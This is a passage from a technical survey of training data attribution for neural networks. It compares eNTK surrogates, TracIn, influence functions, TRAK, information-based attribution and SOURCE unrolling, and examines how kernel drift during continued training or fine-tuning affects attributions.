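| Final eNTK, loss derivatives added up over training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
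| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

(For text, the influence functions used only the last layer's parameters.)

With the same final kernel, weights accumulated over training did best on all four datasets. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss flattens as training converges, which makes its final derivatives less informative. With accumulated weights on CIFAR-10, the final kernel also did better than the eNTK from before training, scoring 3.26 compared with 1.35.

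The first row is the closest thing to a retraining test of the surrogate's own attributions. These attributions did far better than random removal, so they contain information about what retraining would do, but they did worst of the three choices of weight. This surrogate imitated the network's outputs, whereas Engel and colleagues fit theirs to the true labels. The test also covers only negative attributions.

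Work on language models points to the same weakness in the weights. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as that a new function always returns a certain value. They checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents that taught a fact above all others. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had only one, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. EK-FAC, a large-scale approximation to influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%.

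The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). A document's gradient therefore comes mostly from its less predictable words, with almost no contribution from the words that express a well-learned fact. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor 1 − p and scored each document only by its highest-scoring words. In one setting, this raised the share of correct documents found by a plain inner product of gradients from 1% to 100%. For TRAK, dropping 1 − p means omitting the method's weight.

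Finding documents that state a fact is a different task from predicting the effect of removing them, though. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting any one of them should change very little. *TRAK* had already shown how much the two tasks can differ, using a benchmark of real facts. Its method was worse than a simple keyword search at finding passages that stated the fact. But when the researchers deleted the passages that each method ranked highest and retrained, accuracy fell by 34% for TRAK's choices and by 10% for the keyword search's. Deleting the passages that stated the facts lowered it by only 12%. A model might learn a fact from text that doesn't state it, such as learning that people from Korea are Korean from a sentence about Bulgarians.

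Dropping the factor 1 − p helps with more than matching text. On the same benchmark, it also improved the results of deletion and retraining for every method that Yu and colleagues tested, by a factor of up to 4.9.

### Attribution by lost information

A method from 2026 avoids the problem of vanishing errors because it doesn't use errors at all. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, ask how much less certain a prediction would be without some of the training data. They use a Gaussian process, a model that gives every prediction a mean and a variance, with the eNTK as its kernel. With zero prior mean and noise variance σ², the predicted mean is the same as in kernel ridge regression with λ = σ². The variance at a query x is

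v = K(x,x) − K(x,X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹K(X,x).

The information lost by removing a set S of training examples is ½ log(v without S / v with all the data), in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For a given kernel, this formula doesn't depend on the training labels, so a correctly labeled and a mislabeled copy of the same image get the same score. The score also doesn't indicate whether an example raised or lowered the output.

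With two copies of x1, one x2 and σ² = 1, the variance at the query (1,1) is 0.9. Removing one copy of x1 loses 0.13 nats, and removing x2 loses 0.22. Removing both copies of x1 loses 0.51 nats, almost four times as much as removing one, so the score accounts for the fact that the copies can replace each other.

Finding the best set S takes too much computation in general, so Tailor and colleagues also use a simpler criterion called information gain. It measures how much the variance would fall if the model learned only from S. They build the set one example at a time, each time adding the one that most reduces the remaining variance. An example that resembles those already in the set adds little, so the method tends to avoid duplicates.

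They tested it by removing the chosen examples, retraining, and counting how many correctly classified queries became wrong. On clothing images, their methods clearly did best. On CIFAR-10, TRAK was almost as good, and on a text task EK-FAC did better when few examples were removed. Each method could use only one trained network, so TRAK ran without its usual averaging across networks. Every removed example had the same label as the query.

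The differences were larger when the researchers planted small patterns in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, gave those images wrong labels, and looked for the 50 planted images relevant to each query. Information loss found all of them, while EK-FAC found 6% and TRAK 1%. But last-layer similarity found 98.5%, so the task doesn't require tangent features. EK-FAC and TRAK may have failed because the network had learned the planted images so well that the loss derivatives for those images were tiny.

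The methods also worked well for choosing small training sets. Networks trained on 500 images chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random images and 15.7% for images chosen by TRAK. Much of TRAK's disadvantage came from choosing too many images from some classes, and requiring an equal number from each class narrowed the gap.

### Matching outputs and predicting removals

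A surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs exactly and still give attributions that fail completely as predictions of removal. The example with two copies of x1 shows this when one computes an LDS for it. Let the model be the kernel machine itself, so that the surrogate is perfectly faithful, and consider all subsets of two training examples:

| Training subset | Output after refitting | Sum of the surrogate's terms | Sum of influences |
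|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies of x1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| One copy of x1, and x2 (two such subsets) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.74 |

The surrogate's terms rank the subsets in reverse order, giving an LDS of −1, while the influences rank them correctly, giving an LDS of 1. The difference is less extreme on most datasets.

This failure is easy to fix by refitting the surrogate's weights on each subset instead of adding up its original terms. The refitted outputs then reflect duplicates and other interactions, but not how retraining changes the tangent features. Agreement with the original network provides no evidence about the effect of those changes, so testing it requires comparing the refitted surrogate with the retrained networks.

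It isn't clear whether anyone has computed an LDS for the surrogate's own attributions. Tsai and colleagues' deletion test measures something related but narrower. The experiment would take little computation because Vary and colleagues have published the outputs of their retrained networks, including those for 300 subsets of CIFAR-10. One would only need to train the same kind of network on the full dataset, build its surrogate, and compare the summed attributions with these outputs. Scoring the refitted surrogate on the same subsets would show how much of any error comes from adding up fixed terms and how much from the changing kernel.

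## When training continues after the explained checkpoint

A surrogate describes a network at one checkpoint, but people often keep training the network for more epochs or fine-tune it on new data. A surrogate built earlier can then fail in three ways:

- Its outputs no longer match the new network's outputs.
- Its outputs still match, but its attributions differ from those of a surrogate built at the new checkpoint.
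- Its kernel no longer predicts how the next training steps will change the outputs.

These failures need separate checks. For example, if a network keeps learning while its kernel stays constant, the old surrogate's outputs become wrong, but the kernel still predicts the next updates correctly.

### The same prediction, split differently

All three failures can occur in the small network f(x) = a(w·x). At the explained checkpoint, a = 1 and w = (1,0), so the output is 1 at x1 = (1,0) and 0 at x2 = (0,1). The similarities are K(x1,x1) = 2, K(x2,x2) = 1 and K(x1,x2) = 0. Training then continues by gradient flow with a target of 2 for both inputs.

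Under gradient flow, a² and w₁² + w₂² grow at the same rate. Both start at 1, so they stay equal. Once the network fits its targets, aw₁ and aw₂ are both 2, so a²(w₁² + w₂²) = 8. Therefore a⁴ = 8, a² = 2√2 and w₁² = w₂² = √2. The similarity of each input to itself is now 3√2, or about 4.24, and the similarity between the two inputs is √2, or about 1.41. Their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 1/3.

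A surrogate fitted to the old network's outputs still predicts 1 and 0, while the network now outputs 2 and 2. Comparing the surrogate's predictions with the network's current outputs reveals this failure immediately.

Suppose someone instead fits a surrogate to the targets, with no offset and no penalty. The prediction at x1 is then 2 with either kernel:

| Kernel | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
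|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Later | 0.354 | 0.354 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both surrogates and the later network output twice the sum of the coordinates of any query. Comparing their outputs therefore cannot reveal that the attribution of a quarter of the prediction at x1 has shifted from x1 to x2.

The earlier kernel also gives inaccurate predictions for further training. If the target for x1 rises to 3, the errors are 1 at x1 and 0 at x2. A small gradient step of size η then raises the output at x1 by about 4.24η and the output at x2 by about 1.41η. Using the earlier kernel would give increases of 2η and 0.

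### When the old kernel is enough

The old kernel remains useful if it hardly changes after the checkpoint. Let T be the time of the explained checkpoint and t a later time. Under gradient flow, the change in the output between T and t is a sum of loss derivatives times similarities, integrated over that period. If K_T replaces the changing kernel, it can move outside the integral:

f_t(x) = f_T(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ K_T(x,xᵢ) + error, with cᵢ = −∫ ℓ'ᵢ(s) ds from T to t.

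Schwab and colleagues prove that the error is of order ε if the list of similarities between the query and the training inputs stays within distance ε of its value at T. In their proof, though, the constant multiplying ε grows with the length of the extra training and the largest size of the loss derivatives.

A tighter bound is ε times the integral of the size of the loss derivatives. If the remaining errors shrink exponentially, this integral stays finite however long training lasts. If the network can't fit some of its labels, the errors never vanish and the bound keeps growing.

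For the squared loss, training to convergence with a fixed, invertible kernel gives the coefficients

c = K_T(X,X)⁻¹(y − f_T(X)).

The correction for continued training is kernel regression on the errors that remained at the checkpoint. For training that stops earlier, Schwab and colleagues approximate this correction by adding a ridge penalty.

The correction accounts only for the change since T. If a class score rises from 5 to 5.4, the new terms add up to about 0.4 and don't explain the original 5. Schwab and colleagues point out that dropping f_T(x) and fitting the same kernel to the full labels with a different penalty often gives similar predictions. The terms then add up to the whole prediction instead of the change. The similarity is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from their proof.

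Even when the corrected outputs are right, the split can be wrong. In the small network, the output at x1 rises from 1 to 2 after the checkpoint. There are several ways to divide this increase between the two training examples:

| Method | From x1 | From x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the remaining errors, earlier kernel | 1 | 0 |
| Regression on the remaining errors, later kernel | 0.375 | 0.625 |
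| Exact sum over the continued training | about 0.4 | about 0.6 |

The earlier kernel assigns x2 no credit because x1 and x2 had zero similarity at the checkpoint. But x2 had the larger remaining error, and reducing it increased a, which also raised the output at x1. The later kernel comes close to the exact split here, though this isn't guaranteed in general.

### How much kernels change

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured kernel change in image classifiers with

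kernel distance = 1 − Tr(KK')/(‖K‖‖K'‖),

where K and K' are the kernel matrices at two checkpoints and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two matrices, so a change of scale doesn't affect it. For the small network, the distance between the earlier and later kernels is only 0.1, even though a quarter of the prediction at x1 moved to the other example.

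The main experiments used ResNet20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs, then more slowly at a roughly constant rate. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the usual reductions in the learning rate can't be the only cause.

Fort and colleagues measured the kernel's rate of change over intervals of 0.4 epochs, so it is hard to extrapolate to longer periods. The kernel's distance from its starting point initially grows with the square of time if it keeps turning in one direction, but roughly in proportion to time if it moves back and forth at random. Comparing the two checkpoints directly is therefore a more reliable way to tell whether an old surrogate is still usable.

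Fort and colleagues also tested how long a network must train before its kernel is good enough to use for the rest of training. They trained a network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and trained the approximation further. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of using the linear approximation from the start. Switching after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 epochs gave about the same error as ordinary training.

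The approximation starts from the checkpoint's outputs, so this result supports using a fixed kernel to correct an existing network. It is weaker evidence for a surrogate that has to reproduce the whole output. The comparison also covers only average errors, not individual predictions.

A checkpoint doesn't fully determine the kernel later in training. When Fort and colleagues trained two copies of the same checkpoint on different batches, their kernels ended up different. The difference was larger when the checkpoint came from earlier in training.

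### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned a lot, so its kernel might change less. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2026) on two language models with about eight billion parameters, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned the models on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks, mostly with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. After each of ten epochs, they computed the cosine similarity between the current kernel matrix and the one from before fine-tuning.

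Most of the similarities were above 0.99. The lowest averages over three runs were about 0.979, for Llama after one epoch of financial training and for Qwen after ten epochs of medical training. In one financial run, Llama's similarity fell to 0.959 after the first epoch and then rose to 0.999. When the researchers trained all of Qwen's parameters instead of using LoRA, the similarity fell to about 0.985. With moderate learning rates, the similarity stayed near 0.998 or 0.999 even after 50 epochs, but a very high rate made training diverge.

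Cosine similarity doesn't measure changes of scale, but those changes affect only the speed of gradient flow, as they do before the checkpoint. If every similarity doubles, refitting a surrogate without a penalty halves its weights, so the attributions don't change.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound for changes in the kernel's shape. If the similarity stays at or above 1 − ε, training follows the original kernel with time rescaled, plus a disturbance. The disturbance is at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε) times the product of the learning rate, the size of the kernel matrix and the size of the loss derivatives. This factor is about 14% for a similarity of 0.99 and 4.5% for 0.999. The disturbance can accumulate over many steps.

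These percentages may understate the problem, because the original kernel's updates can be much smaller than the product in the bound. Suppose 100 inputs form two groups of 50, with similarities of 1.1 within a group and 0.9 between groups, and the groups then change so that each new group contains half of each old one. The cosine similarity between the old and new kernel matrices is still 0.990, because the large component shared by all inputs hasn't changed. But if the labels are +1 for one old group and −1 for the other, ridge regression can separate the old groups with the old kernel, while with the new kernel it predicts 0 for every training input.

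Subtracting the shared component would expose the change in this example, but it isn't a complete safeguard, because the centered measure that Atanasov and colleagues tried was also too coarse. Wang and colleagues' results are good evidence that the overall kernel is stable, but they don't establish that the attributions are.

They also used the kernel from around the start of fine-tuning to pick 9,000 additional examples from a large general collection, choosing ones with high average similarity to 1,000 examples from the target field. Adding these examples raised the average score by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, while the target examples alone raised it by less than one point. The kernel was therefore useful for predicting which data would help, an easier task than predicting each update.

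Choosing the next training data is also a different task from explaining a past prediction. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones to train it on next.

#### How close is fine-tuning to a linear model?

A more direct test is to compare the fine-tuned outputs with those of a linear approximation around the pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove an upper bound on this gap. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights. Let R be the size of the initial errors. Let A limit how fast the outputs change with the parameters, and let B limit how fast the gradients change. After training for time t, the gap on the fine-tuning data is at most

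2A²R(4BR/λ + 1)(t − (1 − exp(−λt))/λ).

The proof assumes the squared loss, gradient descent with very small steps, and parameters that stay in a region where A and B apply. A strong enough penalty guarantees that the parameters stay there. The bound eventually grows in proportion to t, so it can become too loose to be useful for long runs. A stronger penalty reduces the term 4BR/λ but not the 1 next to it, so it can't make the bound arbitrarily small.

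Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also measured the gap for RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on CoLA and on SST-2, a set of sentences labeled by sentiment. These experiments used the cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimizer, which the proof doesn't cover.

| Task | Penalty λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Gap from the linear model | Accuracy (%) |
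|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

They conclude that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer. The SST-2 results only partly support this. A penalty of 1 kept the weights almost five times closer to their starting values, but the gap between the two models' outputs was larger than without a penalty. The strongest penalty narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

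Without a penalty, the two models' predictions on SST-2 differed considerably, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.54. Assuming natural logarithms, this is the divergence between giving a class a probability of 99% and giving it 55%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also note that Malladi and colleagues had earlier found linear behavior in some fine-tuning runs but not in others.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) shows that the gap vanishes in very wide attention networks. The fine-tuned output equals the pretrained output plus a kernel sum over the fine-tuning examples, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. The result covers regression by gradient descent, with a small learning rate and attention scores scaled differently from those in standard transformers. It doesn't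 give the size of the error for any particular language model.

In all these approximations, the pretrained model's output remains a single term that the sum doesn't divide among the pretraining documents.

### A new stage with different data

A surrogate can also fail because the new training stage drops some of the old data. Suppose the small network has learned to output 2 at both inputs and then trains only on x1, with a target of 3. Gradient flow leaves w₂ unchanged but increases a, so the output at x2 rises to about 2.31.

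Starting from the network's outputs and correcting only the new error at x1 works much better than refitting a surrogate on the combined data. The similarity of x2 to x1 is a third of x1's similarity to itself, so this method predicts 2 + 1/3, or about 2.33, at x2. Refitting with targets of 3 for x1 and 2 for x2 wrongly predicts exactly 2 at x2, as though training were still fitting x2.

If the new stage also replaces the network's last layer, for example to sort images into different classes, the old kernel describes outputs the network no longer has, so a surrogate for the new classes needs new tangent features.

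### Updating the explanation

The remedies differ in what they restore. In the table, C is the number of saved checkpoints. Approximate unrolling estimates the effect of removing an example by following that effect through the later training steps.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the weights with the old kernel | One regression | The outputs, if the old similarities can still express them |
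| Recompute the kernel and refit the weights | New gradients for every training example, and one regression | Attributions for the new checkpoint and predictions of the next updates; the outputs if the new surrogate is faithful |
| Sum over checkpoints | C rounds of gradients | Each example's approximate share of the change during training |
| Approximate unrolling | Up to C times the cost of influence functions | An estimate of what removing an example would do |

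Refitting is enough if only the errors have changed. If the kernel's shape has changed, refitting may correct the outputs but leave the attributions out of date, as in the small network. Recomputing the kernel without refitting can be even worse. With the old weights of 1 and 2, the later kernel predicts about 7.07 at x1 instead of 2.

Random projection makes recomputing the kernel practical, but doing so at every checkpoint still takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense to test the new kernel on a small sample of inputs first.

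A new surrogate describes only the new checkpoint, and its attributions don't show when in training an example mattered. Summing attributions over checkpoints, as TracIn does, preserves some of that history, but the sum may miss rapid changes in the kernel if the checkpoints are far apart.

#### Following an example through later training

None of these sums predicts what would have happened if an example had been missing from the start. Unrolling addresses this question by differentiating through the training run. If an example gets a little extra weight, each step k that uses it changes the parameters by an additional −(ηₖ/B)gₖ per unit of extra weight, where ηₖ is the learning rate, B is the batch size and gₖ is the gradient of the example's loss.

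Later steps change the effect of this push. If the parameters differ by δ before a step, they differ by about (I − ηₖHₖ)δ after it, where Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The total effect on the final parameters is the sum of all the pushes, each multiplied by the matrices from every later step. Unlike standard influence functions, this calculation doesn't assume that training has converged, and it accounts for when the network saw the example.

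Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no exact application to a network with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and uses an average Hessian and an average gradient for each one. In a direction with curvature σ, a later segment of n steps with learning rate η multiplies an earlier push by

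exp(−ηnσ).

For 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is about 0.00005 when σ = 1 and 0.90 when σ = 0.01, so later training almost erases an early example's effect in steep directions and mostly preserves it in flat ones.

Within a segment, the pushes combine into the average gradient times (1 − exp(−ηnσ))/σ, up to a constant. This factor is close to 1/σ in steep directions and to ηn in flat ones. Influence functions with a damping term of 1/(ηn) scale the gradient in nearly the same way, so they are approximately SOURCE with a single segment. The length of training then determines the damping, which people otherwise have to tune by hand.

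The practical version of SOURCE uses a Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian. For the squared loss, this approximation depends only on the tangent features, so each segment effectively has its own eNTK.

Bae and colleagues usually used six checkpoints in three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as influence functions. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces this to about three times as much. They compared SOURCE with TracIn, TRAK and influence functions by linear datamodeling score. For networks trained close to convergence, SOURCE scored highest on nearly every task.

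SOURCE's advantage was clearer when training was incomplete or had two stages. One test used networks trained for only three epochs on data with partly corrupted labels. SOURCE did better than both TracIn and influence functions. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on the fully trained networks.

In another test, networks first learned to classify images from several domains, such as digits rotated by different angles, and then trained on one more. The researchers asked how removing first-stage examples would affect the final network. SOURCE could multiply the first-stage effects by the factor for the second stage, while TRAK and influence functions required combining both stages into one dataset. In these two settings, SOURCE with a single training run typically beat the other methods even when they averaged over ten networks.

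SOURCE assumes that gradients and curvature stay roughly the same on average within a segment. Fort and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is least accurate in the first few epochs, when the kernel changes fastest. Using more segments would help but take more computation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that SOURCE also assumes the gradients and curvature at different steps are independent.

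Training is random, so the difference between one run with an example and one without it may be mostly chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore proposes predicting how removing an example changes the distribution of possible trained networks.
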